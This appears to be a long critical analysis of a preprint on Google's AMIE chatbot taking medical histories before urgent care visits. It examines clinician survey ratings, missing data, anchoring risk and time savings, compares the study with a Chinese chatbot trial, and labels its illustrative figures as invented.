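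Clinicians were neutral in seven surveys and found the preparation somewhat unhelpful in four. A written history may have added little in some of these visits. Skin problems, joint pain or injury, and back or neck pain made up 36 of the 98 diagnoses, and clinicians usually need to examine the patient to assess these problems. The preprint doesn't break down the ratings by complaint, so this is only a guess.

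The survey asked about preparing with "the AMIE-chat", which covers the transcript, the summary and the list of possible diagnoses, so the answers don't show how useful clinicians found the summary on its own. The preprint also doesn't report any check of the summaries against the transcripts. If AMIE left a symptom out of a summary, the treating clinician would have noticed only by reading the transcript or hearing about it from the patient.

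The clinical evaluators compared AMIE's list of diagnoses with the treating clinician's, without knowing which was which. They judged the two equally good in 67 of the 98 cases, preferred the clinician's in 18 and preferred AMIE's in 13. So AMIE usually gave clinicians a list about as good as the one they would write after the visit. The comparison is limited because the treating clinicians had seen the patient and some had read AMIE's list before writing their own. The team also cut the longer list in each pair, usually AMIE's, to the length of the shorter one.

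Clinicians reported harm from the preparation in one of 44 surveys, and nobody chose "very harmful". In 30 surveys, they called it harmless or somewhat harmless. In the other 13, they chose "neither harmful nor harmless", which is hard to interpret because anything that does no harm is harmless. They may have meant that the material made no difference.

In that case, AMIE had listed a possible cancer, and the harm came from what the patient had read in the chat, although the question was about the clinician's preparation. Other clinicians may have taken the question more literally and considered only whether the document had misled them. Clinicians also answered without knowing how the patient's illness would turn out, so they could not report later harm, such as a delayed diagnosis.

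In 28 surveys (64%), clinicians agreed or strongly agreed that they trusted the information. In one survey the clinician disagreed, and most of the rest were neutral. Clinicians rated the preparation helpful in 33 surveys, so in at least five they found it helpful without saying they trusted the information. A clinician can still use an unverified history as a starting point and check it with the patient.

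The survey included a question about clinicians' reasons, but the preprint doesn't report their answers, so it's unclear what the neutral clinicians doubted. They might have suspected that AMIE had summarized the conversation badly, that its diagnoses were wrong, or that the patient had described the problem inaccurately.

### Three quarters of what?

The preprint's abstract says only that clinicians "found AMIE's output useful". How impressive the 33 helpful ratings are depends on which visits one counts.

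In 33 of the 44 surveys (75%) from clinicians who had a chance to review the summary, the clinician found it useful. This is the best figure for judging the summary itself, because it excludes clinicians who had no chance to read it.

Among all 60 returned surveys, the share is 55%, which is better for judging the service as the clinic received it, including the delivery problems. A clinic considering a similar system would want both figures, since better software might fix the delivery without changing the summaries.

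Clinicians are known to have found the preparation helpful in 34% of all 98 visits. Their opinions are unknown for the 38 visits without a survey, so the figure does not mean that they disliked the preparation in the other 66%.

### How precise is the 75%?

Even for the clinicians who answered, 44 surveys are a small sample. For 33 of 44, the 95% interval is about 61% to 85%, using the standard Wilson method. This is the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well, allowing for chance. If the clinic repeated the study with many more patients, the share of clinicians who found the preparation helpful could plausibly be closer to three in five.

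The harm rate is also uncertain, because one harmful rating in 44 (2%) is compatible with a true rate of up to about 12%.

These intervals are valid only if each survey is an independent opinion, but some clinicians must have answered more than once. There were 44 surveys, and at most 42 clinicians had a study patient (11 attendings, 5 nurse practitioners and 26 residents, if every resident visit involved a different resident). Repeated answers are probably common, because the 11 attendings had most of the visits.

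Six surveys from one clinician provide less information than six from different clinicians, because a clinician's habits carry over from one visit to the next. An attending who likes having a long history in advance might rate all six documents helpful, while a colleague who prefers to start fresh might rate none of them helpful.

Statisticians often estimate the loss with a figure called the design effect:

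design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the average number of surveys per clinician, and r is how similar one clinician's answers are to each other, from 0 (no more alike than answers from different clinicians) to 1 (always the same). The preprint gives neither number. If clinicians returned four surveys each and r was 0.3, the design effect would be 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9, so the 44 surveys would be equivalent to about 23 independent ones. The interval would widen to roughly 55% to 88%.

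The result would probably still be favourable after this correction, since even the lower end of the wider interval is above half. But the interval accounts only for chance, not for the possibility that the clinicians who returned surveys liked AMIE more than those who didn't.

### What could the missing surveys hide?

The 38 missing surveys could greatly change the overall result. The table below shows what share of all 98 visits would have had a favourable rating under three assumptions.

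| Assumption about the 38 visits without a survey | Visits rated helpful, out of 98 |
|---|---|
| No clinician read the material and found it helpful | 33 (34%) |
| Clinicians resembled those who answered | about 54 (55%) |
| Every clinician read the material and found it helpful | 71 (72%) |

The first and last rows are unlikely extremes. The rating among readers alone is just as uncertain. If all 38 clinicians had read the material, the 75% would fall to 40% (33 of 82) if none of them had found it helpful and rise to 87% if all of them had.

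The missing ratings were probably somewhat less favourable than the ones the team received. Clinicians who hadn't opened the email had little to report, so they had less reason to fill in the survey. Those who had just benefited from a good summary would be more willing to do the researchers a favour. However, clinicians also skip surveys for many unrelated reasons, such as a full waiting room, and a strongly annoyed clinician might have welcomed the chance to complain.

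Missing surveys matter even more when measuring harm, because harm is rare and a single extra case would double the count. The physicians who supervised the AI completed all their surveys, so the team had a safety report on every chat. But these physicians didn't see how clinicians used the document afterwards.

The team could narrow this gap without new surveys by reporting how many attendings, residents and nurse practitioners returned the existing ones, and whether ratings differed between the groups. Staff emailed the summaries, so there should also be a record of when each was sent. The team could use those records to count how many of the 98 visits gave the clinician a realistic chance to read the summary beforehand.

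### Did the survey steer clinicians towards praise?

After rating helpfulness, clinicians had to explain why the preparation had been "helpful or unhelpful". The question offered three sample reasons:

- the information let the clinician focus their questions more narrowly
- it let them provide care more efficiently and effectively
- it uncovered something they would not otherwise have learned

All three examples favour AMIE. The survey could have included an unfavourable one, such as a summary that was too long or repeated what was already in the patient's record.

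The samples are more likely to have influenced the written explanations than the ratings, because the rating came first. Clinicians could still have read ahead or gone back to change an answer, and those who completed several surveys had already seen the samples by their second survey. The wording didn't prevent criticism, since clinicians rated the preparation unhelpful in four surveys. Later questions were more balanced, covering why clinicians did or did not trust the information and why it had or had not changed their behaviour (more than half thought it had).

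The preprint reports none of the written answers, which would be the best evidence on what made a summary good or bad. The four clinicians' reasons for calling the preparation unhelpful would be especially valuable, because a summary that contains errors needs a different fix from one that is accurate but arrives too late or takes too long to read.

The clinicians may also have answered generously because they had volunteered for the study and people at their own hospital had helped run it. Most of the clinic's attendings did not take part, and those who did may have been more interested in AI than their colleagues.

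### What did clinicians say in interviews?

Researchers asked the ten clinicians with the most study patients how useful the transcripts and summaries were and how they affected the clinic's work. They analyzed the notes the same way as those from the patient interviews.

The interviewees said AMIE's summaries often contained more detail than standard intake notes. They compared its transcripts and summaries to the work of a third-year medical student. In the United States, students usually begin working with patients full time in the third of four years of medical school. At that stage, they tend to take long, careful histories and suggest possible diagnoses, which a supervising physician checks before acting on them.

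The comparison suggests that AMIE was thorough, but that clinicians wouldn't have relied on its work without checking it. It may also imply that the summaries included too much, since students often find it hard to tell which details matter. Brodeur and colleagues don't quote the clinicians directly or say how many made the comparison, so it is hard to know how much of this the clinicians meant.

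The AI supervisors placed AMIE higher, calling it a "resident-level tool" that works best with clear supervision. The gap may be because the two groups saw different things. Supervisors watched AMIE question patients live, and were impressed by its follow-up questions and by how it brought rambling accounts back to the important details. The treating clinicians saw only the resulting document, which they could compare with the patient's record and what the patient told them in person. AMIE couldn't see that record, so its summaries could leave out an old diagnosis or a medicine that the patient forgot to mention.

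Supervisors also worried that AMIE might produce very broad lists of possible diagnoses in complex cases. They raised this as a hypothetical problem, but AMIE's lists were generally longer than the clinicians' own. A longer list is more likely to include the correct diagnosis, but it also gives the clinician more to rule out.

The ten clinicians interviewed were the busiest participants, so they were better able to notice recurring faults and less likely to judge AMIE on one unusually good or bad summary. But most of them were probably attendings, who had most of the visits. A resident with less experience might find a suggested diagnosis more useful, or might be less able to spot a wrong one. The ten may also have filled in a large share of the 44 surveys, in which case the interviews and survey ratings partly repeat the same people's opinions.

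According to the preprint, the clinicians agreed overall that AMIE was a valuable tool. Their only reported complaint was that the document arrived outside their usual preparation time, so they had to review the same patient more than once. The preprint does not mention errors or omissions in the summaries, even though the surveys show that clinicians were sometimes neutral about them or found them unhelpful. Either the ten clinicians had no such criticisms or the researchers left them out of a short account.

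A larger study offers some support for the favourable reception. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, a review of AI-assisted intake, describes a randomized trial in China of PreA, a chatbot that interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. PreA wrote reports containing a history, suggested diagnoses and suggested tests. In an analysis of 2,069 participants, specialists rated these reports more helpful than those for patients in the control group. Of the 72 physicians who found PreA useful or very useful, 56 named history collection among its most valuable features. It is therefore plausible that the Boston clinicians also valued the history at least as much as the list of diagnoses.

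Unlike the Boston study, the PreA trial had a comparison group, but its control reports gave only the patient's age and sex. Almost any medical history would be more helpful than that. In a more demanding test, the Boston clinicians would have rated AMIE's summaries for some patients and good intake notes written by a nurse for others.

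## Did the summaries change what happened in the visit?

In 25 of the 44 visits where clinicians had been able to read AMIE's material, they thought it may have changed what they did. In interviews, some described visits in which they spent less effort on collecting facts and more on advice and decisions. But nobody observed the visits or recorded which questions, tests or treatments were different.

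### The clinicians' answers

After each visit, Brodeur and colleagues asked the clinician whether having the AMIE chat beforehand may have changed how they acted in the consultation.

| Answer | Surveys, out of 44 |
|---|---|
| Definitely yes | 9 (20%) |
| Probably yes | 16 (36%) |
| Neither yes nor no | 10 (23%) |
| Probably no | 5 (11%) |
| Definitely no | 3 (7%) |
| No answer | 1 (2%) |

"Yes" answers outnumbered "no" answers by about three to one. The 95% interval for the share of "yes" answers, calculated as for the helpfulness ratings above, is about 42% to 70%. It would be wider if it accounted for clinicians who answered several times.

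The question's wording makes even the firmest answers ambiguous. A clinician who chose "definitely yes" may have been certain that there was a change, or only that there might have been one.

As with the helpfulness ratings, clinicians had to imagine the visit without AMIE. That is easy when they ask about something unexpected in the summary, such as a recent trip abroad, but much harder when the summary mentions a fever they would have asked about anyway. The ten undecided answers may reflect this difficulty.

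In at least eight of the 33 surveys in which clinicians rated the preparation helpful, they did not say that it may have changed their behaviour. They may have valued the confirmation or felt better prepared.

A "yes" also doesn't mean that the visit went better. When AMIE listed a possible cancer and made a patient anxious, the clinician may have had to spend part of the visit calming the patient, which would also count as a change in behaviour.

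The question also covered more than the summary. A patient who has typed out their symptoms may describe them better in the visit, even if the clinician never opened the email. The team could have begun to separate the effect of the document from the effect of the chat on the patient by asking the 16 clinicians who had no chance to read the material how well prepared their patients seemed.

### From collecting facts to checking them

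The ten clinicians who gave interviews said that patients who had chatted with AMIE arrived with their thoughts and questions in a coherent order. They contrasted these patients with those who had searched for their symptoms online and brought in conflicting information that wasn't about their own case. The patients who had used AMIE seemed to have a more personal understanding of their problem and to be less anxious about it.

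A clinician who had read the summary could check the facts instead of collecting them. In an ordinary visit for knee pain, the clinician might ask when the pain began, what makes it worse, and whether the knee swells or locks. With a summary, they could ask the patient to confirm that the pain started after a run two weeks ago and is worse on stairs, then examine the knee. That would leave more time in the appointment to decide whether to try exercises first or order a scan.

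The interviewees said that with the summaries they built rapport faster, had more opportunity to explore the patient's concerns, and spent more of the visit on counselling and treatment. They also thought that patients took a larger part in decisions.

Some of these observations are more reliable than others. Clinicians know whether they were checking an existing history or taking a new one, and they can usually tell when a patient is well organized. They are less able to judge whether a patient felt involved in a decision.

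It is also unclear how much AMIE contributed to patients being organized. Some had joined the study because they wanted to sort out their thoughts before a short appointment, and they might have come prepared anyway. Talking with the AI supervisor after the chat could also have reduced patients' anxiety and helped them decide what to ask.

The change seems less regular in the surveys than in the interviews. Brodeur and colleagues call the shift to checking facts a "consistent pattern", but in 18 of the 44 surveys, clinicians were undecided about whether AMIE had changed their behaviour or said it probably or definitely had not. Both can be true, because clinicians looking back over several patients may best remember the visits where the summary made a difference.

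### What did patients notice?

The patients interviewed also thought AMIE improved their visits. They said it made communication easier, for instance by giving the clinician a history of the conversation, and increased trust. Brodeur and colleagues report this in a single sentence, without examples.

The researchers asked patients who had already had their visit to compare it with usual care, but the others could only say what they expected to happen. The preprint doesn't give the size of either group, so it is hard to know how many patients were speaking from experience.

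The survey after the visit would be better evidence, because 88 patients completed it. They were asked whether they agreed that:

- the clinician had appeared well informed before the visit
- the clinician had asked thoughtful, concise questions that suited their symptoms
- they had not had to repeat unnecessary information

The preprint doesn't report the answers. The statement about repetition is especially relevant because patients should have had less to repeat if clinicians were really checking facts they already had.

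The team could also compare patients' answers when their clinicians had read the material with patients' answers when they had not. Many patients would not have known which group they were in, so their expectations would have influenced the result less. The groups would be small and might differ in other ways, since a clinician with no time to read may also have had a more rushed visit. Even so, this comparison would come closer to measuring the material's effect than asking clinicians to imagine a visit without it.

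### Could AI improve relationships between patients and doctors?

According to the headline of Schaekermann's October post for Google, the Lancet study suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships. This cautiously worded claim has some support from the interviews, in which clinicians said they built rapport more quickly and patients spoke of greater trust. It is a reasonable hypothesis for a later study to test.

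However, the study did not measure patients' relationships with their clinicians. Patients rated how well AMIE had built a relationship with them, but did not answer the same question about their clinician. Many relationships with primary care doctors develop over years, whereas this study followed one urgent care visit, sometimes with a clinician who was not the patient's regular doctor. Even after a friendly first meeting, the patient may never see that clinician again.

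In the preprint, Brodeur and colleagues treat the question as unsettled. They say future research will need to explore how to fit AI conversations into trusted physicians' work in a way that enhances their relationships with patients. The March post by Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam was closer to the evidence than the later headline, because it attributed the claim that conversations were more collaborative to interviews with clinicians.

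The randomized trial of PreA, the Chinese intake chatbot described above, provides better evidence. According to *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, patients and the people accompanying them rated ease of communication with the specialist at an average of 3.99 out of 5 when the patient had used PreA without staff assistance, compared with 3.44 without PreA. Those who had used PreA also rated the physician as more attentive.

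That is a difference of about half a point, and because the trial assigned patients at random, PreA's patients were probably not better communicators to begin with. The result makes the Boston clinicians' account more believable. But the trial covered specialist visits at two Chinese centres, and a consultation that is easy to follow is only one part of a good relationship.

A chatbot could also make relationships between patients and clinicians worse. Some Boston patients liked getting health information from AMIE because it didn't intimidate them the way a clinic often did. If patients told the chatbot things they would not tell a doctor, the clinician might learn more from the transcript, but the patient would be no more comfortable talking to the clinician. Brodeur and colleagues also cite a review of research on patients' views, in which losing human connection was among the main concerns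 about medical AI.

Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of the Royal College of GPs, the UK's professional body for family doctors, told Hits Radio in response to the Lancet paper that AI should support the relationships doctors build with patients over time, not replace them, and that a doctor's knowledge of a patient's history and circumstances plays an important role in diagnosis. AMIE lacked that knowledge because it could not see patients' records. Tzortziou Brown also pointed out that a doctor had supervised every chat and spoken to the patient afterwards, so the study can't show how safe or effective the approach would be without that involvement.

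### Did AMIE change treatment?

Hits Radio reported that the technology may change doctors' approach to treatment in some cases, and that clinicians in the Lancet paper thought AMIE may have changed their approach in more than half of cases. This matches the preprint's figure of 25 of 44.

The preprint's survey question covered anything the clinician did in the consultation. A clinician who asked one extra question but prescribed the same treatment they would have prescribed anyway could truthfully answer "yes". The figure of more than half therefore doesn't measure how often treatment changed.

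The study design also limited AMIE's influence on treatment, because the team withheld AMIE's management plans from clinicians. AMIE could still have influenced treatment indirectly. A clinician who read about a symptom, or a diagnosis they had not considered, might have ordered a different test and then chosen a different treatment. Some transcripts also contained suggestions about next steps.

In the blinded comparison, clinical evaluators judged AMIE's plan and the clinician's equally good in 47 of the 98 cases. They preferred the clinician's in 26 and AMIE's in 25. If the clinicians had seen AMIE's plans, they might have improved their own in those last 25 cases by borrowing from AMIE's.

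Clinicians who followed AMIE's plans too readily might also have wasted money or asked patients to do things that were hard to arrange. The evaluators gave the top grade for practicality to 91 of the clinicians' plans and 73 of AMIE's, and the top grade for cost effectiveness to 86 and 66. Clinicians had more information, since they could examine the patient and read the medical record.

These grades don't show whether reading the summary changed a clinician's plan, because no clinician also made a plan for the same patient without reading it. The team could at least use the plans it had already collected from patients' charts to check whether clinicians who had read AMIE's material ordered more tests or made more referrals than those who hadn't.

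### Could AMIE's list lead clinicians astray?

The physicians who supervised the chats warned about anchoring, which means giving too much weight to the first diagnosis one hears, and over-reliance, where a clinician accepts what the AI has written without checking it properly. They were warning about what could happen, since they didn't watch the urgent care visits.

Clinicians received AMIE's ranked list of diagnoses before they met the patient and formed their own opinion, so they could have anchored on it. In 25 of the 98 cases, the final diagnosis was not among AMIE's first three suggestions, so a clinician who considered only those would have missed it.

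Whether seeing the list helps overall depends on how strongly clinicians react to good and bad suggestions. Suppose that a correct first suggestion raises a clinician's chance of reaching the right diagnosis by *g*, and a wrong one lowers it by *l*. AMIE's first suggestion was right in 55 cases and wrong in 43, so the expected change would be:

change in correct diagnoses = 55 × *g* − 43 × *l*

If both effects were 10 percentage points, clinicians would get 5.5 more diagnoses right and 4.3 more wrong, a net gain of about one correct diagnosis. If a wrong suggestion instead lowered the chance by 15 points, there would be a net loss of about one. These effect sizes are invented, but they show why average accuracy is a poor test for anchoring. It could rise slightly even if AMIE led clinicians to misdiagnose several patients they would otherwise have diagnosed correctly.

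Clinicians could not have used AMIE's confidence to tell which suggestions to doubt. Brodeur and colleagues used another AI model to score AMIE's working diagnoses at each point in the chats. In the chats where its first suggestion was right, AMIE became more accurate as it asked more questions. In the others, it was about as accurate at the end as at the start, but its confidence still rose. Brodeur and colleagues compare this to premature closure, a common bias in which physicians settle on a diagnosis too early. They conclude that showing physicians AMIE's reasoning would be unlikely to improve their diagnoses.

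Removing the list from the document wouldn't fully solve the problem, because AMIE chooses its questions based partly on the diagnoses it is considering. If it decided early that a patient's back pain was a muscle strain, it might ask a lot about lifting and little about fever or weight loss. The main drawback of having clinicians check facts instead of collecting them is that they could find everything in the summary correct and still miss an infection.

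Large gaps of this kind were probably rare in Boston. The evaluators gave AMIE's systems review, the routine questions about symptoms in other parts of the body, the top grade in 96 of 98 chats. Clinicians could also catch gaps by examining the patient and consulting the record. When a resident saw the patient, the attending physician who approved the plan had not been sent AMIE's list, although it could still have influenced the attending through the resident.

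It is unclear from the clinicians' diagnoses whether anchoring occurred. Their lists were usually about as good as AMIE's, which could mean that clinicians copied AMIE or that both reached sensible conclusions independently. Comparing visits where the clinician had read AMIE's list with visits where they hadn't would help, but only 16 surveys came from clinicians who hadn't read it. If AMIE's first suggestion was wrong as often in those visits as elsewhere, it would have been wrong in about seven of them, too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

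Specialists in the PreA trial were in a similar position, because they could read the chatbot's suggested diagnoses before speaking to the patient. The better communication ratings are not evidence that they avoided anchoring on those suggestions, since a doctor who is confidently pursuing the wrong diagnosis can still listen well and explain things clearly.

Researchers could directly test whether AMIE's list of diagnoses changes clinicians' own diagnoses by randomly giving some clinicians only the patient history AMIE collected and others the same history with the list. They would then compare the two groups' diagnoses, separately for cases where AMIE was right and cases where it was wrong.

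Doctors can also question AMIE directly and challenge its answers. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes general cardiologists who consulted AMIE while preparing their assessments. Some asked it for specific facts, while others worked through test results with it and built arguments for and against possible diagnoses. The Boston clinicians had a fixed document, so they could not ask AMIE why it had ranked one condition above another. Asking might expose a weak suggestion, but a doctor could also use the conversation to collect arguments for a diagnosis they already favoured.

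A simpler precaution would be to send the history before the visit and show AMIE's list only after the clinician has written down their own. This would protect the clinician's first impression, but the clinician might then see a useful suggestion only after the patient had gone home. Showing the list during the visit, once the clinician has taken the history and examined the patient, would leave time to ask another question.

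## Did the visits take less time?

Brodeur and colleagues do not report how long the urgent care visits lasted, so their preprint can't show whether AMIE shortened them. They don't report how long the chats took either. The best measurement comes from a trial in China of a different chatbot, where consultations with specialists became more than a minute shorter, but had lasted only a few minutes before.

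The Boston study tested whether an AI system could feasibly have a meaningful clinical conversation with a patient before a visit, according to MedPath's copy of the trial registration, *AMIE's Clinical Conversational Abilities in an Urgent Care Setting*. None of the primary or secondary outcomes in the preprint measures time. The list of main findings at the top of Live Well News's report on the Lancet version doesn't include a time saving. A journalist would probably have included one if the paper had reported it.

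The team may still be able to work out some of these times. AMIE's software logged its working diagnoses at every turn, so the logs probably show when each chat began and ended. If the clinic records the start and end of appointments, the team could also compare the 98 visits with other urgent care visits from the same months. That comparison would have to account for age, because the study's patients were younger than the clinic's usual ones and might have had shorter visits anyway.

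### What patients could say about efficiency

In the survey after the visit, patients rated how strongly they agreed that it had felt more efficient than it would have without AI. Brodeur and colleagues don't report these ratings, or the ratings for whether the clinician had seemed well informed and whether patients had to repeat themselves.

The answers would be useful, but they couldn't replace timing the visits. A patient may call a visit efficient because it covered a lot, even if it ran late. Patients also had to imagine the same visit without AMIE, and there was no matching statement for those who thought the chat had slowed the visit. The statement about repetition is more concrete, since people can remember being asked the same thing twice. But a clinician who checks the history AMIE took will make the patient repeat some of it, which the patient may or may not consider unnecessary.

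In interviews, clinicians said that AMIE streamlined care, and the AI supervisors saw potential to save time on history-taking. Neither group gave an estimate in minutes. The clinicians also said they spent more of the visit on counselling and treatment, so any time saved on history may have made visits better without making them shorter.

AMIE could even have made some visits longer. A patient who arrives with a list of possible diagnoses may want to discuss each one, and one who has had time to think may bring up a second problem. But extra concerns don't always take extra time. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* describes a study in which 20 family physicians asked patients whether there was either "something else" or "anything else" they wanted to discuss. When physicians said "something else", fewer concerns went unaddressed than in earlier visits, and the visits did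 not become longer.

### The time the process added

Much of the work happened outside the appointment, and some of it existed only because this was a study.

| Step | Whose time it took | Would it remain in routine use? |
|---|---|---|
| Consent form and three surveys | Patient | Mostly not |
| Logging in and sharing a screen | Patient and supervisor | Logging in would |
| The chat | Patient and supervisor | Yes for the patient |
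| Talk after the chat | Patient and supervisor | Only with a supervisor |
| Storing and emailing the transcript | Research staff | Not if software did it |
| Reading the material | Treating clinician | Yes |

Patients often had difficulty setting up. They needed a username and password created for the study, and had to let the video call use their microphone and share their screen. Some needed a supervisor to guide them through these steps.

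The chats probably varied a lot in length. AMIE put no limit on questions at the end, and older patients often took a long time. Slow replies may also have lengthened some chats, and the team switched to a faster model midway because of them. The chats after the switch would better indicate how long patients would spend with such a system now.

A supervising physician watched each chat live for safety, so every minute a patient spent typing also took a minute of the physician's time. The supervisor then talked to the patient and filled in a short survey. This supervision almost certainly took more of physicians' time than any other part of the process.

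The treating clinicians had a smaller burden, but some called the process inefficient because AMIE's material arrived outside their usual preparation time. A clinician might review a patient's record in the morning, receive the email at lunchtime, and then have to recall the case or reopen the record to understand the new information.

Brodeur and colleagues think a better workflow could solve this. They cite research in which preparation made visits more efficient and improved physicians' connection with patients. If clinicians received the document at the time they normally prepare for visits, they would not need a second review, but they would still have to read the document.

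### How a shorter visit can cost more time

The minutes in this example are invented. The first column shows an ordinary visit. In the second, the clinician reads the full transcript at a separate time and a supervisor attends the chat, as in the Boston study. In the third, the clinician reads only a short summary during their usual preparation, and nobody supervises the chat.

| Minutes | Ordinary visit | Study arrangement | Short summary, no supervisor |
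|---|---|---|---|
| Usual preparation | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Reading AMIE's material | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Reopening the record | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Visit | 20 | 16 | 16 |
| **Treating clinician's total** | **23** | **25** | **20** |
| Supervisor's set-up, chat and talk | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| **Total for both** | **23** | **65** | **20** |

The visit is four minutes (20%) shorter in both arrangements with AMIE. In the study arrangement, however, the treating clinician spends two minutes more on the patient overall, including work outside the visit, and the supervisor spends another 40 minutes.

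For the treating clinician, the calculation is:

time saved = *v* − (*r* + *d*)

Here *v* is the minutes cut from the visit, *r* is the minutes spent reading, and *d* is the minutes lost to reviewing the patient twice. The study arrangement gives 4 − (4 + 2) = −2, and the short summary gives 4 − (1 + 0) = 3. The length of the document therefore matters as much as its effect on the visit. A clinician who reads a long transcript carefully may catch errors in the summary, but could easily spend more time reading it than it saves.

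The patient spends more time overall in every version with AMIE. If the chat takes 30 minutes and the visit is four minutes shorter, the patient still spends 26 more minutes in total. That may be worthwhile for someone who wants to organize their thoughts at home, but the patient is doing some of the work that the clinician used to do in the appointment.

### Did a similar chatbot save time?

The randomized trial of PreA, the Chinese intake chatbot, measured how long visits took, which the Boston study did not. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe the trial in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*. It involved 111 specialists from 24 disciplines at two teaching hospitals in western China. Patients were randomly assigned to use PreA on their own, use it with help from staff, or see the specialist without using it. The final analysis included about 690 people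 in each group, some of whom were relatives or others who had come with a patient.

The specialists received PreA's report, or the bare control report, immediately before the consultation. The researchers timed each consultation from when the patient and physician started talking until the end.

| Average time in minutes | PreA alone | No PreA |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's chat | 3.51 | None |
| Physician's reading | 0.25 | 0.07 |
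| Consultation | 3.14 | 4.41 |

Consultations were 1.27 minutes shorter when patients had used PreA without staff help, or 28.7% (95% interval 22.7% to 34.8%). They were almost as short when staff helped, at 3.17 minutes, so patients apparently didn't need assistance for the chatbot to save time. Physicians spent 0.25 minutes on the reports for both PreA groups combined.

Reading the reports took up little of this saving. Physicians spent about 15 seconds on a PreA report and 4 seconds on a control report, so the net saving was roughly 65 seconds per patient. They also had no separate email to read, which avoided the double review that annoyed some Boston clinicians. Patients who used the chatbot spent 6.65 minutes talking to it and the physician combined, compared with 4.41 minutes for those who saw only the physician. The chat may not have delayed them if it took place while they were waiting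 for their turn.

Tao and colleagues also looked at how physicians used the time saved. Physicians in the trial saw an average of 28.5 patients per shift, while similar physicians outside it saw 24.8. Patients waited about 34 minutes in both groups. The researchers matched the physicians by specialty, shift and job title but did not assign them at random, so those who took part may simply have worked faster. If PreA caused the increase, physicians used the time to see more people, whereas the Boston clinicians described longer discussions with the same patient. Only 60 of the 111 specialists thought PreA reduced their workload.

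A shorter consultation is less valuable if the physician saves time by copying the chatbot. To check, Tao and colleagues tested whether a statistical classifier could identify from a physician's notes which patients had used PreA. It did little better than guessing. They also found no significant differences in the notes on history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. This is some evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show that physicians were as likely to reach the right diagnosis in less time.

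The history may not have been the main reason for the time saved. Of the 72 physicians who found PreA useful, 63 valued its suggested diagnoses and 56 valued its collection of the history. This makes it less likely that clinicians mainly want a chatbot to collect facts, and a history without suggestions might have saved less time.

### Would Boston clinicians save as much?

The Chinese specialists had much more to gain from an intake chatbot than the Boston clinicians did. Many patients in China go straight to a hospital specialist without a primary care referral, so the specialist may know nothing about them. The Boston patients were already registered at the clinic, their clinicians could consult their records, and triage staff had noted the complaint. A summary from AMIE would have repeated some of this information.

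It is also unclear how the result applies to longer appointments, and primary care visits in the United States usually last much longer than four minutes. For a hypothetical 20-minute visit, the saving would be almost six minutes if it stayed at 28.7%, but just over one minute if it stayed at 76 seconds. The smaller figure might be closer if a chatbot mainly replaces a few opening questions, because a longer visit also includes an examination, explanations and treatment decisions that the chat can't replace.

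Clinicians also had less to read with PreA. Its chats took about nine turns, patients could speak instead of typing, and its reports took seconds to read. AMIE's interviews were longer, and the Boston clinicians received the whole transcript along with the summary. If they spent four minutes reading, as in the invented example, and the visit was 76 seconds shorter, they would still spend more than two and a half minutes longer on each patient.

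The PreA trial is good evidence that an intake chatbot can shorten consultations. I expect a smaller percentage saving in a clinic like the one in Boston, and possibly none once reading time is included.

### Google's randomized study

Google has announced a study with Included Health, a US healthcare provider, that could offer a more relevant comparison (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026, *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*). The study would recruit consenting patients from across the country and compare the AI with standard clinical practice in remote care.

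The researchers described giving physicians back time with their patients as a possible benefit of medical AI, but they did not specify time, or anything else, as an outcome measure. They wrote more generally about learning how helpful and safe the AI is and what patients and clinicians think of it. When they announced the study on 3 February 2026, it had not started and still needed approval from an ethics board.

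Remote visits should be easier to time, because software can record when a call begins and ends. To find out whether the AI saves clinicians time, the researchers would also need to measure how long clinicians spend reading its output, supervising it and writing notes afterwards. Even then, the result might not apply when clinicians examine patients in person, as they did in many of the Boston visits.

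## Would the reactions be the same in ordinary care?

Patients' reactions would probably be somewhat less favourable in ordinary care, where nobody would pay them to chat and no physician would go over the conversation with them afterwards. But some of the study's conditions, such as the special logins and screen sharing, made reactions less favourable than they would otherwise have been. Clinicians' reactions are harder to predict, because better delivery of the summaries could help them, but clinicians less enthusiastic than those in the study might rate the same summaries lower.

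### The missing comparison group

The study had no comparison group, which makes it hard to tell how much of a good rating was due to AMIE, though it didn't affect the ratings themselves. The researchers planned the study this way from the start. A copy of its registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, a website that lists clinical trials, calls it observational, meaning it didn't assign people to different treatments.

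Suppose the researchers had instead randomly assigned patients to chat with AMIE, fill in an ordinary intake form, or do nothing before their visits. Comparing the form with nothing would show how much writing the problem down beforehand helps, and comparing AMIE with the form would show what the conversation adds. To use invented figures, if 50% of patients with no intake thought their clinician was well informed, compared with 70% with the form and 75% with AMIE, a clinic could get most of the benefit from a form.

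The other groups would also help to interpret the improvement in attitudes to AI. If scores rose by 0.3 points among patients who used AMIE and by 0.1 among those who only answered the surveys, AMIE's effect would be about 0.2. A fair test would require giving all the groups the same payment and a similar call with a physician. Otherwise, the difference between groups would include the effects of the payment and the call.

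Each clinician should see patients from every group, so that a clinician who rates everything highly does so for every group. But clinicians might start asking questions from AMIE's summaries in every visit, which would make the groups look more alike than they should.

Such a trial would have to be much larger. Suppose clinicians found AMIE's summary helpful in 75% of visits and a good intake form helpful in 60%. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual threshold of p < 0.05, the number of ratings needed in each group is roughly:

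n = 7.84 × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.60 × 0.40) / 0.15² ≈ 149

The 7.84 comes from the chosen threshold and the 80% chance, and 0.15 is the difference between the two rates. The Boston team got usable ratings for 44 of 98 visits. At that rate, it would need about 330 visits per group, and recruiting both groups at the study's pace would take more than four years. A faster study would need several clinics to take part or clinicians to return many more surveys.

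Brodeur and colleagues list the single-arm design among the study's limitations and call for larger comparative studies. They consider 100 patients enough to judge safety and feasibility. That is reasonable for feasibility, because counting how many patients finish a chat doesn't require a comparison group. But their abstract also reports "a positive impact on preparedness", which the study couldn't measure without a comparison group to show what would have happened otherwise.

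### A physician on the call

Patients knew that a physician was reading along, and Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the ratings in the surveys and interviews (the Hawthorne effect).

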